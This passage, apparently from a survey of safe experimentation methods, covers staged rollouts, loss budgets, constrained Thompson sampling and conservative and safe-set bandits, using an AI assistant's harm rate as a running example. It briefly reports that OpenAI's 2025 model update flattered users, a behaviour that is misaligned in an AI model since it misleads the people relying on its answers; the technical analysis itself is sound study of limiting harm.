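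Suppose the assistant's operator applies the same rule to the 1.5% threshold, with equal prior weights and a 1% traffic share. A variant with a true harm rate of 1.8% answers 7,000 requests in the week. The odds against it reach 100 to 1 only about 20% of the time, so roughly 80% of such variants receive more traffic.

LinkedIn defends the rule by arguing that waiting longer at a small share of traffic adds little information, while a larger share would give a clear result sooner. That is reasonable for a 1% change in revenue, which the company can recover from. When the possible harm is serious, a week without a clear result is a reason to keep the share unchanged or extend the trial.

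#### The replay of 484 experiments

Xu and colleagues tested SQR by replaying 484 past experiments that had each run at 50% of traffic for at least a week. They used the data from that week to simulate smaller shares. The table compares the recommendations at a 5% share after one day and after seven days.

| After one day | Stop on day seven | Move up on day seven |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 8% | 1% |
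| Wait | 2% | 31% |
| Move up | 0% | 58% |

All the experiments that SQR would have moved up after one day would also have been moved up after seven. This shows that early recommendations are stable, but not that they are correct, since nobody knew the true effects. The 31% that waited and then moved up include those that moved up by default.

In a replay of the full sequence, starting from 1% of traffic, 71% of experiments reached 50%. They took a median of 12 days, about half as long as the real experiments had taken. SQR stopped the other 29% before they reached 50%, 13% of them at the 25% share, though many of the stopped experiments probably tested features meant to change a metric. The sample also excludes any experiment that LinkedIn abandoned before a full week at 50%, so the replay provides little evidence about how SQR handles the most harmful experiments.

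#### Expected loss as an alternative

Many companies approve a change if the confidence interval for its effect includes zero. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026) criticises this rule in the context of Meta's "neutral launches", such as software upgrades that should leave user metrics unchanged. Almost any change passes when there is little data, because the interval is wide, and even a trivial decline fails when there is a great deal of data.

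They propose limiting the expected loss instead. If m is the measured effect, with positive values meaning improvement, and s is its standard error, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = s\,\varphi\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) - m\,\Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right),$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. The formula averages over all the effects that the data leave plausible, counting improvements as zero, and assumes no prior knowledge of the effect. For a given m, it grows as the estimate becomes noisier. The table applies both rules to the assistant's harm rate, with a limit of 0.15 percentage points on the expected loss.

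| Requests per version | Harmful answers, baseline | Harmful answers, variant | Interval rule | Expected loss | Expected-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | Launch | 0.18 points | Block |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | Block | 0.10 points | Launch |

Alcain and colleagues checked their method against 17 past decisions by an expert committee, which had launched 14 changes and blocked three. With a limit of 1% on the expected relative loss, the method reproduced all 17 decisions. When they set the limit without using the decision being tested, the method missed one of the three blocks. A simpler rule based on the probability of any decline did equally well, because the 17 experiments had similar precision. The sample is small, and agreement with the committee does not show that the committee was right. The limit also applies to an average loss and has no failure probability,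 so a launch that passes can still turn out much worse than the limit.

### Many metrics at once

Most LinkedIn experiments have more than 100 closely watched metrics. If an experiment stopped whenever the odds for one metric reached 100 to 1 against, false alarms would be common. SQR therefore adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. With 100 metrics, a single metric stops the experiment only if its odds reach 10,000 to 1 against, but ten metrics can together stop it if each reaches 1,000 to 1.

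To move up to more traffic, the experiment must avoid such a stop, and the test must find the risk tolerable on at least 80% of the metrics. Requiring a clear result on all 100 metrics would block nearly every experiment. But the undecided metrics could include the one that measures harmful answers, so an operator would want to test that metric separately.

At the 50% step, LinkedIn applies a stricter rule to its few most important metrics. A decline in any of them that is significant at the 5% level prevents an automatic move to 100%. The other metrics go through the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, under which a single bad metric among 100 needs a p-value of 0.001 or less to count as significant.

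Alcain and colleagues suggest two ways to combine expected losses. An operator can judge a launch by its worst metric, which suits limits that nobody should trade away, such as those on server errors. Alternatively, the operator can use a weighted sum of the losses. Under either method, a gain in one metric cannot cancel a loss in another, because an expected loss is never negative.

### A loss budget for the whole rollout

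SQR's tolerance applies to a day at a time, so small daily losses can add up over a long rollout. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, instead give the entire rollout one loss budget B. Their algorithm chooses the number of users who receive the variant at each stage so that

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{total loss} < B) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The total loss is the sum, over everyone who received the variant, of how much better their outcome would have been on the baseline. Each user sees only one version, so the operator can't observe this loss directly and has to estimate it from the control group, the users who stayed on the baseline. The budget for this loss is fixed, whereas the conservative bandit constraint allows more loss as the baseline accumulates more reward.

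#### From the budget to the next group

The algorithm first divides δ among the stages. If δ_t is the risk at stage t, the division must satisfy

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\delta_t) \le \delta.$$

With δ at 5% and ten equal stages, each gets about 0.51%. The algorithm then estimates the total loss so far plus the loss from giving the variant to m more users. This estimate has a mean ℓ_t(m) and a variance v_t(m), and m must satisfy

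$$\ell_t(m) + z_t\sqrt{v_t(m)} \le B,$$

where z_t is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability δ_t. The mean rises or falls in a straight line with m, and the variance is quadratic in m, so moving ℓ_t(m) to the other side and squaring gives a quadratic equation. The algorithm uses the largest m that meets the condition, up to half of the stage's users. If no m does, nobody receives the variant.

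Take the priors from the paper's simulations, a budget of 500, and ten stages of 500 users. Before any data arrive, each version's average outcome has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 100, and individual outcomes have a variance of 10 around the average. The expected loss is therefore zero, and the condition becomes

$$2.57\sqrt{200m^2+20m} \le 500.$$

The 200 is the prior variance of the difference between the two averages, and the 20 is the variance from a user's two possible outcomes. The positive solution is 13.7, so the first stage admits 13 users.

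This number is low because enormous effects are plausible under the prior. A prior variance of 1 for each average would allow 132 users, but that would be dangerous if the variant were worse than that prior suggests. Once data arrive, the prior matters much less. The table shows the second group, assuming the control users average 0 in the first stage.

| Average outcome among the 13 users | Users in the second stage |
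|---|---|
| +1 | 250 (the maximum) |
| 0 | 206 |
| −1 | 140 |

The operator can also save part of the budget for later. Li and colleagues simulated a feature that starts out harmful and improves with each stage, as software does when engineers fix its faults. Saving some of the budget sped up the rollout, because enough remained to expand it once the effect became positive. With a small budget and a low δ, the rollout sometimes never reached 50%.

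#### When the effect keeps falling

In 5,000 simulated rollouts with a stable effect, the loss exceeded the budget in about 1.2% of runs, well below the 5% allowed. The rate was similar when outcomes were not normally distributed, because the algorithm relies on averages over many users.

When the effect started at zero and worsened by 1 per user at each stage, control failed and the budget ran out in about 18% of runs. Suppose the results at each stage match the true averages exactly. The 13 users in the first stage show no harm, so the algorithm admits 206 in the second, who lose 1 each. It then estimates a loss of about 0.94 per user and admits 101 more, for a predicted loss of 95. Their true loss is 2 each, or 202 in total. The algorithm stops there with a total loss of 408, and in a real run chance variation can easily use up the remaining 92 of the budget.

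The error comes from pooling all past stages as if the effect were constant. The proof requires an effect that stays roughly stable or improves, a prior that is not too optimistic, and variance estimates that are not too low. It also assumes that one user's treatment does not affect another's outcome. With an assistant, the first condition could fail if people gradually learned to misuse the variant. An operator who suspects this can give recent stages more weight or keep part of the budget in reserve, though neither restores the 5% guarantee.

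#### Comparison with fixed timetables

Many rollouts follow a timetable. Apple's App Store, for example, offers developers a fixed seven-day schedule for app updates. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) compared timetables at Uber with a rule similar to that of Li and colleagues, which picks the largest group for which the chance of exceeding a loss tolerance is at most 10%. They added artificial harm to two datasets, one real and one synthetic, and simulated 200 rollouts on each.

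| Method | Runs over the tolerance, synthetic data | Runs over the tolerance, real data |
|---|---|---|
| Slow timetable | 5% | 12% |
| Fast timetable | 9% | 22% |
| Risk-based rule | 10% | 12% |

The risk-based rule kept risk near its 10% target on both datasets, while the risk under a timetable depended on the data. It detected the harm sooner on average, after 44 hours on the real data compared with 52 and 58 for the timetables. The comparison favours the risk-based rule somewhat, because its prior was set for a harmful change of about the size that Zhao and colleagues simulated. They still recommend starting with a timetable, which is easier to build and understand, and moving to the risk-based rule if the rollout needs tighter control. When there are several metrics, they suggest working out the group size each one allows and using the smallest.

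### Adaptive allocation by constrained Thompson sampling

A staged rollout normally tests one variant. When there are many, a bandit algorithm can shift traffic towards the better ones during the trial. Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm, draws a random value for each variant from the range of effects that are plausible given the data, then chooses the variant with the highest value. A variant with uncertain results sometimes gets a high value, so it continues to receive some traffic.

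Kalagarla, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TSMOO*, extend the method to several metrics at Amazon. The algorithm takes a draw for each variant on every metric and discards any variant with a draw below that metric's threshold. From the rest, it picks the variant with the highest draw on the main metric, such as revenue. If none remains, it picks the "least infeasible" variant, the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Repeating this a million times gives the probability A_i that variant i is picked.

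The algorithm does not use these probabilities as traffic shares directly, because a clear favourite would take nearly everything. It splits traffic between a winner and a runner-up, which it finds by drawing again until a different variant wins. The share of variant i is

$$\phi_i = \beta A_i + (1-\beta)\sum_{j \ne i} A_j\,\frac{A_i}{1-A_j}.$$

With Amazon's default β of 0.5, three variants with winning probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% receive 49%, 38% and 13% of the traffic not reserved for the baseline. The baseline keeps a fixed share of all traffic. If that share is 10%, the leading variant receives about 44% of the total.

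The traffic shares change every day, which can distort a simple comparison of averages. Suppose the assistant's variant and baseline both have a harm rate of 1% on an easy day and 2% on a hard day. If the variant gets 1% of traffic on the easy day and 50% on the hard day, its overall harm rate is 1.98% and the baseline's is 1.34%. Kalagarla and colleagues avoid this error by comparing each variant with the baseline over matching periods.

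#### Constraints on selection, not on harm

TSMOO uses its thresholds to predict whether a variant will pass a later test, which typically lasts four weeks. In the simulations, passing that test requires at least a 66% probability of improvement on each metric. The thresholds do not limit harm during the two-week exploration, because the variants together still receive 90% of traffic even if all of them violate the thresholds. With four variants of the assistant that all have a 4% harm rate, this would produce 3,700 harmful answers a day instead of 1,000. To limit harm, an operator would have to cap the variants' combined share or return their traffic to the baseline when none looks safe.

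Kalagarla and colleagues simulated trials with 12 variants and counted a run as a success when at least one of the algorithm's top three choices was a true winner. When three variants were true winners, TSMOO succeeded in 92% to 94% of runs, compared with 84% to 90% for Thompson sampling on a single metric and 89% to 94% for a method that eliminates weak variants during the trial.

They also simulated novelty effects, in which the best variants do badly for the first three days and the others look better than they are. TSMOO's success rate fell to between 64% and 66%, still ahead of the two alternatives, but choosing three of the 12 variants at random would succeed 62% of the time. Continuing to try every variant helps when early results are misleading, but the benefit over chance was small in this test. The paper does not report how much harm users experienced during the simulated trials.

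Spotify's *What is a Multi-Armed Bandit?* gives reasons for keeping bandits out of product experiments. An ordinary bandit maximises one metric and may send more users to a variant that damages another metric. Shifting traffic also makes effect sizes harder to estimate. Spotify does recommend bandits for choices such as headlines, where feedback is fast and a mistake does little harm to each user. TSMOO partly addresses the first objection, but only for metrics available within a day. Amazon checks slower metrics in the later test.

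### Minimum and maximum shares

Operators often set a minimum share for each version so that they continue to learn about it. Under TSMOO, a variant with a 0.1% chance of winning receives about 0.25% of the variants' traffic when the favourite has an 80% chance. That would be about 225 of the assistant's requests a day, too few for operators to notice soon if the variant improved. TSMOO sets no minimum for individual variants, but it gives the baseline a fixed share, so operators can always compare the variants with it.

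A very small share can also cause harm. Some platforms split both creators and viewers between the two versions, so that viewers see only creators assigned to the same version. Viewers in a group with few creators then have less content to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) recommends measuring this loss first, then using the smallest share that keeps it tolerable and still gives the trial enough statistical power. Because each trial uses two such groups, a platform that needs 25% in each can run only two trials at once.

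Capping a variant's share of traffic limits the damage from a mistaken estimate and preserves a comparison group. LaunchDarkly sells software for controlling releases, and its documentation page *Creating guarded rollouts* limits any step before full release to 50% of traffic, explaining that a valid comparison needs equal traffic for the new and old versions. Uber also uses equal groups, which prevents the distortion from easy and hard days. At Kuaishou, *AgentX* assigns trials to separate groups of users and, when possible, picks groups that behaved alike before the trial.

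#### What the platforms do with weak evidence

LaunchDarkly's current system requires a minimum number of users at each step. If too few have received the new version, it extends the step, and if there are still too few after that, it can roll the release back. This is the opposite of LinkedIn's seven-day default. Once the release has enough users, however, it can advance unless the system detects a regression. LaunchDarkly's *Guarded rollouts* defines a regression as a confidence interval lying entirely on the worse side of zero, so a harmful variant can still pass if its interval is wide enough to include zero.

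Restarting a rollout can also increase the total number of users exposed to the new version. LaunchDarkly reassigns users each time, so three attempts at a 10% share would reach about 27% of users in total, even though no more than 10% would have the new version at any moment.

Other platforms rely on alarms that the operator must define. Datadog's *Progressive Rollouts and Canaries* describes releases that pause or stop automatically when a guardrail metric worsens. Amazon's SageMaker, which hosts machine-learning models, returns all traffic to the old version if an alarm goes off during the monitoring period. This works only if the operator has set up such alarms, according to AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring*. Neither mechanism would have detected the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 update without a metric for it.

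Moving from 50% to 100% adds risk because it doubles the number of users exposed and removes the comparison group. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) adds that effects measured at a small share of traffic can change at full scale, and recommends a 50% stage to help reveal this. LinkedIn sometimes keeps about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month after release. Xu and colleagues recommend this only when a team expects the effect to change over time, because no one had learned from most of these holdback groups at LinkedIn.

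## Conservative bandits: exploring within a loss budget

A conservative bandit learner builds up its loss budget by playing the baseline and uses it to try new arms, whereas a staged rollout can start with a fixed budget. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem through a fictional company, Zonlex, whose manager wants to test new web pages. The company needs cash to operate, so its revenue must never fall more than 10% below the current level. A standard bandit algorithm could easily break that limit early on.

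The manager's requirement is the conservative bandit constraint, under which the learner's total expected reward after every round t must be at least (1 − α)b₀t, where b₀ is the baseline's mean reward. The budget is the amount by which the total exceeds this minimum, and it must never fall below zero. Each baseline round adds αb₀ to the budget. Each play of a new arm with mean μ changes it by μ − (1 − α)b₀, which is a loss if μ is below (1 − α)b₀.

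### The algorithm step by step

The learner does not know the true means of the new arms, so it has to check the budget with confidence bounds. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), does the following in each round:

1. It computes an upper and a lower confidence bound on the mean reward of each new arm.
2. It proposes the optimistic arm, the one with the highest upper bound. An arm with little data has a wide interval, so this rule favours arms that are either good or uncertain.
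3. It adds up a pessimistic total. Each past baseline round counts as b₀, and each past trial counts as the current lower bound of the arm tried. The proposed arm's lower bound is added for the present round.
4. It plays the proposed arm if the total is at least (1 − α)b₀t. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

Suppose b₀ is 0.5, α is 0.1, and there is one new arm whose lower bound is 0. After n baseline rounds, the pessimistic total for a trial is 0.5n, and the limit is 0.45(n + 1). The total reaches the limit when n is 9, so the first trial comes in round 10. In general, the first trial can come only after (1 − α)/α baseline rounds, whatever the value of b₀.

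One trial gives little information about the arm, so its lower bound stays at 0 and the learner needs nine more baseline rounds before the next trial. Suppose the arm's true mean and measured average are both 0.6. With δ at 5% and the simplest confidence formula in the paper, the lower bound stays at 0 for about 90 trials. When it starts to rise, the learner also gets credit for earlier trials, because step 3 applies the current bound to every past trial. After about 650 trials and 1,500 baseline rounds, the learner no longer needs the baseline. With α at 5%, it would need about 3,700 baseline rounds.

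Wu and colleagues compare this with a simpler method, BudgetFirst, which plays only the baseline until its loss budget is as large as the most a standard bandit algorithm could lose over the whole run. If that loss is 1,000 units over a million rounds, and each baseline round adds 0.05 units to the budget, BudgetFirst needs 1,000/0.05, or 20,000, baseline rounds before it first tries another action.

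### The price of the constraint

Let Δ_i be the gap between the mean reward of the best arm and that of new arm i, and Δ₀ the same gap for the baseline. With K new arms, Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB meets the constraint in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ, and that its regret is at most

$$\sum_{i\ge 1,\ \Delta_i\ne 0}\left(\Delta_i+\frac{4L}{\Delta_i}\right) + \frac{\Delta_0}{\alpha b_0}\left(2K+2+6L\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\max\{\Delta_i,\ \Delta_0-\Delta_i\}}\right).$$

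L comes from the confidence bounds and grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The first sum is the regret from trying inferior new arms, which an unconstrained learner would also incur. The rest is the regret added by the safety constraint, which comes from playing the baseline when a better arm exists. Halving α doubles this added regret. It also shrinks as the baseline gets closer to the best arm, and is zero if the baseline is the best arm.

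The worst-case regret bound grows as √(KTL) + KL/(αb₀), where the constraint adds the second term to the ordinary regret. BudgetFirst has a worse guarantee because its bound multiplies the ordinary regret by 1/(αb₀), which is 20 in the example.

No algorithm can avoid this price altogether. For any method that meets the constraint in expectation, Wu and colleagues show that there is some set of new arms on which its expected regret is at least

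$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51.5\,\alpha b_0},\ \frac{\sqrt{KT}}{7.2}\right\},$$

provided T is large enough. This matches the worst-case upper bound apart from constants and the factor L. With four new arms, b₀ at 0.5 and α at 0.1%, the first figure is the larger one for about 310,000 rounds. With α at 10%, the second is larger for every T that the theorem covers, so in this lower bound a loose constraint adds nothing to the ordinary cost of learning. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, later improved the lower bound by calculating how much budget a learner must collect from the baseline.

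Wu and colleagues simulated a baseline with a mean of 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse arms at 0.4, and averaged the results over about 4,000 runs. With α at 10%, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the unconstrained algorithm. Another algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had low regret because it explored heavily at the start, but it broke the constraint in those early rounds.

The upper bound is much too loose to predict these results. For this set of arms, the main term for the regret added by the constraint is 300L, five times the ordinary regret term. Over 10,000 rounds, this term exceeds 5,000 even with the tighter of the paper's two formulas for L, while always playing the worst arm would give a regret of only 2,000. The theorem is useful for understanding how the added regret changes with α and the baseline, but an operator has to run a simulation to estimate its size.

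### Contexts and linear rewards

A news site's best headline depends on the reader, and the site's baseline is usually a rule for choosing headlines. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the constraint to this case by comparing the learner's total reward with what the baseline rule would have earned from the same readers. They assume that reward is linear in the features of the reader and headline, so every trial helps to narrow a single confidence ellipsoid for the weights on those features. Their algorithm, CLUCB, proposes the action with the highest plausible reward. It then computes the lowest total reward that any weights in the ellipsoid would give for all trials, including the proposed one, and takes the action if that total meets the limit.

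They prove that the number of baseline rounds has an upper limit that does not depend on how long the learner runs. Because the learner keeps improving, the reward its trials may have lost, including the margin for error, grows roughly as the square root of the number of trials. The loss that α permits grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it eventually exceeds the possible loss permanently. In Wu and colleagues' bound, by contrast, the loss due to the constraint still grows slowly with the number of rounds, because it depends on L.

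Kazerouni and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 100 actions, using the tenth-best action as the baseline. CLUCB never broke the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds. The same algorithm without the safety check broke it in a significant share of those rounds, especially when α was small. Over 40,000 rounds, the two algorithms' average regret per round converged, sooner when α was larger.

### Less wasteful checks

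Most of the extra regret from conservative exploration comes from uncertainty about the budget. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given its true budget, and its regret almost matched that of the unconstrained algorithm (*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, 2020). The standard version, which has to estimate its budget, had much higher regret because it kept playing the baseline long after it had enough budget to explore.

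Wu and colleagues' check is wasteful partly because it subtracts a separate margin for each arm, as if every arm's average were too high at the same time. Garcelon and colleagues start from the rewards the learner has received and subtract one margin for the whole sum. If the learner has tried ten arms equally often, this margin is about a third of the total of the separate margins, because errors on different arms partly cancel.

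The other source is that Conservative UCB chooses between only two actions. If the optimistic arm fails the check, it plays the baseline, even though a third arm might pass and teach the learner something. Garcelon and colleagues choose the arm with the highest upper bound among those that pass. They tested both changes on 70 simulated problems with ten arms each and reported the problem on which their method had the smallest advantage. The single margin alone cut regret by 43%, the wider choice of arms by 12%, and the two together by 51%. On the Jester dataset of joke ratings, with α at 1%, their method had less than half the regret of CLUCB.

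Du and colleagues apply the constraint to the reward actually received, so they need no margin for past trials. Before each trial, they add up the rewards so far and assume that the trial will earn nothing. In the example with b₀ at 0.5, the first trial still comes in round 10. If it earns 1, the learner can run two more trials immediately, whereas Conservative UCB would go back to the baseline for nine rounds. The method works with any standard bandit algorithm, and the extra regret from the constraint does not grow with the length of the run. The baseline's reward may also vary, as long as it stays within a known range.

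#### Checking only at set times

Because a manager may review performance only every few days, Garcelon and colleagues also study a constraint that applies only at regular checkpoints. Between checkpoints, the learner may exceed the loss budget as long as playing the baseline until the next checkpoint would bring it back within budget. With a checkpoint every 100 rounds and the same figures as before, the learner can make its first ten trials in rounds 1 to 10 and then play the baseline for 90 rounds. Under the original constraint, it would make them in rounds 10, 20, and so on up to 100. The possible loss by round 100 is the same, but the learner gets its information much earlier. In their experiments, regret fell as the checkpoints became less frequent.

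#### An uncertain baseline

These methods mostly assume that the learner knows b₀, which is reasonable if the operator has used the baseline for years. If the learner has to estimate b₀, it can use confidence bounds instead and set the target with the upper one. In Wu and colleagues' regret bound, this only raises one constant from 6 to 7.

In practice, the penalty can be much higher. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) considers a new action identical to the baseline. Suppose the data place their shared mean between 0.4 and 0.6, and α is 5%. A check that bounds the two means separately compares the worst case for the action with the best case for the baseline and gets 0.4 − 0.95 × 0.6 = −0.17, so the action appears to use up budget. But the two means are equal, so the action must add at least 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 to the budget.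 Cheng bounds the difference directly and rechecks all past rounds whenever new data arrive.

The table shows how often each method fell back on the baseline in simulations of 200 rounds, with 20 earlier observations to start from.

| Check | Earlier data from varied actions | Earlier data from the baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Bound on the difference | 19.4% | 91.8% |
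| Bound on the difference, with past rounds rechecked | 0.5% | 12.1% |

The last column is closer to most operators' situation, because their logs come mainly from the baseline. None of the three methods violated the constraint, but the simulated rewards were exactly linear and never changed over time.

### Neural models and human preferences

Many rewards are not linear in any convenient set of features. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) replaces the linear model with a neural network, for which reliable confidence sets are hard to build. The paper uses costs instead of rewards, and the learner's total cost must stay within 1 + α times the baseline's. The network predicts each action's cost, and the learner picks an action at random, with lower probabilities for actions with higher predicted costs. The learner plays it if the predicted total cost, plus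 a margin for the network's errors, is within the limit.

The margin after m trials is 16√(m(R + ln(4/δ))), where R is at least 1 and measures how much worse the network predicts than the best model of its type. With δ at 5%, the margin after 100 trials is at least 371, although the total loss over those trials cannot exceed 100. The learner therefore has to build up a lot of unused loss budget before the proof allows much exploration. The regret bound grows roughly as √(KT log T), plus a term that grows only as log T. Both results assume that some model of the network's type gives the true expected losses, and the bound for neural networks also requires a very wide network.

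Deb and colleagues tested two versions on six classification datasets, treating each class as an action. Both satisfied the constraint and had lower regret than conservative linear UCB over 5,000 rounds. The baseline always chose the same class, which makes it much easier to match than a policy that engineers have tuned for years.

Language models often learn from people's choices between two answers, which give no absolute reward to add up. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, show that applying CLUCB's check unchanged in this setting can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They score each answer by its probability of beating the best one available, and require the total score of the better answers in each pair to keep up with the baseline's total. Comparing the baseline with itself would give a random result and no information, so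 when their learner falls back, it pairs the baseline with the answer it can learn most from.

A pair that contains the baseline always passes, however bad the other answer is. That is reasonable if a user can ignore the worse answer, but not if the worse answer contains a dangerous drug dose, because the user might follow it.

### When past gains pay for later harm

The constraint suits Zonlex because money saved in one month can cover losses in the next. Suppose the assistant's operator uses it for safety, with harmless answers as the reward. The baseline gives 99 harmless answers per 100, and an α of about 0.5% lowers the required average to 98.5. Thirty days on the baseline build up a budget of 15,000 extra harmful answers. The operator could then give everyone a variant with a 4% harm rate for six days, producing 24,000 harmful answers instead of 6,000, and still meet the constraint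 every day.

A bandit algorithm would normally drop such a variant quickly because its measured reward would be low. But the constraint does not require the algorithm to drop it, so the constraint gives little protection when the measurements are late or wrong. If users only report bad advice a week later, all six days could pass before the learner received the reports.

Finding a better arm weakens the constraint further. In the example with b₀ at 0.5, an arm with a mean of 0.6 adds 0.15 to the budget in every round. After a million rounds the budget is 150,000, enough to play an arm that earns nothing for 333,000 rounds. If the operator then adds an untested arm, the constraint hardly limits how often the algorithm can play it. The operator could prevent this by capping the budget, or by making the better arm the new baseline and resetting the budget.

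A different limit can also keep savings from building up. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) allows a total expected loss against the baseline that grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles the logarithm. A stricter option applies the limit to each round or episode separately. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue for this with the example of a robot that must avoid damage in every attempt at learning to walk. Their learner cannot build up savings, so it explores by mixing the new policy with the baseline, using only as much of the new policy as a pessimistic estimate allows.

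This protection need not add much more regret than a cumulative constraint does. In Li and colleagues' regret bound, the term due to the constraint is proportional to Δ₀/κ², where κ is the loss the operator tolerates per episode and Δ₀ is the gap between the baseline and the best policy. For the cumulative constraint, Yang and colleagues' lower bound has Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)). The first is three times the second when Δ₀ is twice κ, and nearly equal to it when the baseline is close to the best policy. Neither term depends on the number of episodes.

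#### Who bears the loss

The people harmed by the trials may not be those who benefit from the savings. Limiting the loss in every round does not solve this if the loss is averaged over people. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), a network of agents takes a shared action in each round, and the constraint applies to their average reward. Suppose ten clinics each earn 0.5 under the baseline and α is 10%. An action that leaves nine clinics at 0.5 and gives the tenth nothing has an average reward of 0.45, which just meets the limit. Protecting the tenth clinic requires a separate constraint and budget for each clinic.

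#### A baseline that changes or disappears

All these budgets also depend on what the baseline would earn now. Suppose easier requests raise the baseline's mean from 0.5 to 0.6, but the learner still uses the old figure. A new arm that earns 0.5 appears to add 0.05 to the budget in each round. The true floor is now 0.54, so the arm falls short by 0.04 in each round, and the learner could keep playing it indefinitely without detecting a violation. Estimating b₀ from data does not help once the learner stops playing the baseline, because it gets no new data on it. The operator therefore has to keep sending the baseline some traffic, even after the algorithm no longer needs to play it.

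Sometimes the baseline is no longer available, for instance because a supplier has withdrawn the old model. *SHPRR* (2026) studies a learner that knows the old policy's average reward but can never play that policy. The operator gives the learner a starting budget, which shrinks with each result below the old average and grows with each result above it. If the budget runs out, the learner cannot rebuild it by returning to the old policy, so the starting budget has to cover its early mistakes.

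## Safe sets that grow as data arrive

A conservative bandit learner can take a harmful action if its earlier results were good enough to offset the harm. For a drug dose or a robot's movement, an operator may instead require every action to stay within the limit. The learner then cannot test whether an action is safe by trying it, so it must infer this from the safe actions it has already taken. It starts with an action known to be safe, tries others close to it, and uses the results to tighten its cost estimates. Another action joins the safe set when the upper confidence bound on its cost falls to the limit or below.

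The clinic in the earlier dosing example used this method when it gave half doses to 100 patients and then certified 0.68 of a full dose as safe. Suppose it keeps treating groups of 100 at the largest dose allowed, and its estimate of the mean cost of a full dose stays at 1.0.

| Patients treated | Pessimistic cost of a full dose | Largest dose allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.17 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
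| 300 | 1.08 | 0.74 |

With perfect knowledge, the clinic could allow 0.80. It needs roughly 2,200 patients to reach 0.78, because the margin for error shrinks only as the inverse square root of the amount of data.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

With many actions in the safe set, the learner also needs a rule for choosing among them. Pacchiano and colleagues pair the pessimistic cost described earlier with an optimistic reward, the highest reward that the data leave plausible. Write r̂(x) and ĉ(x) for the estimated reward and cost of action x, and m(x) for the confidence margin. Leaving out small differences between the two margins, the rule is

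$$x_t = \arg\max_x\ \hat r(x) + \alpha\, m(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat c(x) + m(x) \le \tau.$$

The multiplier α is at least 1. The table applies the rule to three treatments, with α at 1 and a threshold of 0.8.

| Treatment | Estimated reward | Estimated cost | Margin | Optimistic reward | Pessimistic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
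| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The learner chooses B. It has a lower estimated reward than A, but it might be better, and trying it is safe. C has the highest estimated reward and is probably safe, but its pessimistic cost is over the threshold.

Excluding C causes a problem for learning as well as for the patient. In an ordinary bandit, the optimistic value of the chosen action is at least as high as the true reward of the best action, so the learner never loses more in a round than its margin for error. With a safety constraint, the best action may be outside the safe set. The learner could then settle on a mediocre action that it has already estimated well, and never collect the data that would show the best one is safe.

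### How slack affects regret

Pacchiano and colleagues solve this by raising α, which makes uncertain actions more attractive. The α they need depends on the starting action's slack, τ − c₀, where c₀ is that action's cost.

Suppose the starting action has a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5, the threshold is 0.8, and the margin on the best action is 0.1. The best action's true cost is at most 0.8, so its estimated cost is at most 0.9 and its pessimistic cost at most 1.0. The learner cannot take it yet, but it can take a blend of 60% of the best action and 40% of the starting one, because 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the blend's reward is at most 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 below the best. If the extra optimism about the blend covers this shortfall, the usual argument works again. That requires

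$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{2(1-r_0)}{\tau - c_0},$$

where r₀ is the starting action's reward. In the example α is 4.3. If the slack were 0.03 instead of 0.3, the certified blend would contain much less of the best action, and α would have to be 34.

The regret bound is proportional to α. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

$$\left(1 + \frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\right) d\sqrt{T},$$

where d is the number of features. Regret still grows as the square root of the number of rounds, as it does without a safety limit, but a starting action close to the threshold makes the bound much larger. A starting action with a high reward makes it smaller, because the learner loses less while it waits.

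No algorithm can escape the effect of slack altogether. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is some problem on which its regret is at least

$$\frac{1-r_0}{21(\tau-c_0)^2},$$

provided the run is long enough. With r₀ at 0.5, this is about 240 for a slack of 0.01 and 24,000 for a slack of 0.001, though the second figure applies only to runs of about 22 million rounds or more. They leave open whether the square in this formula is the best possible.

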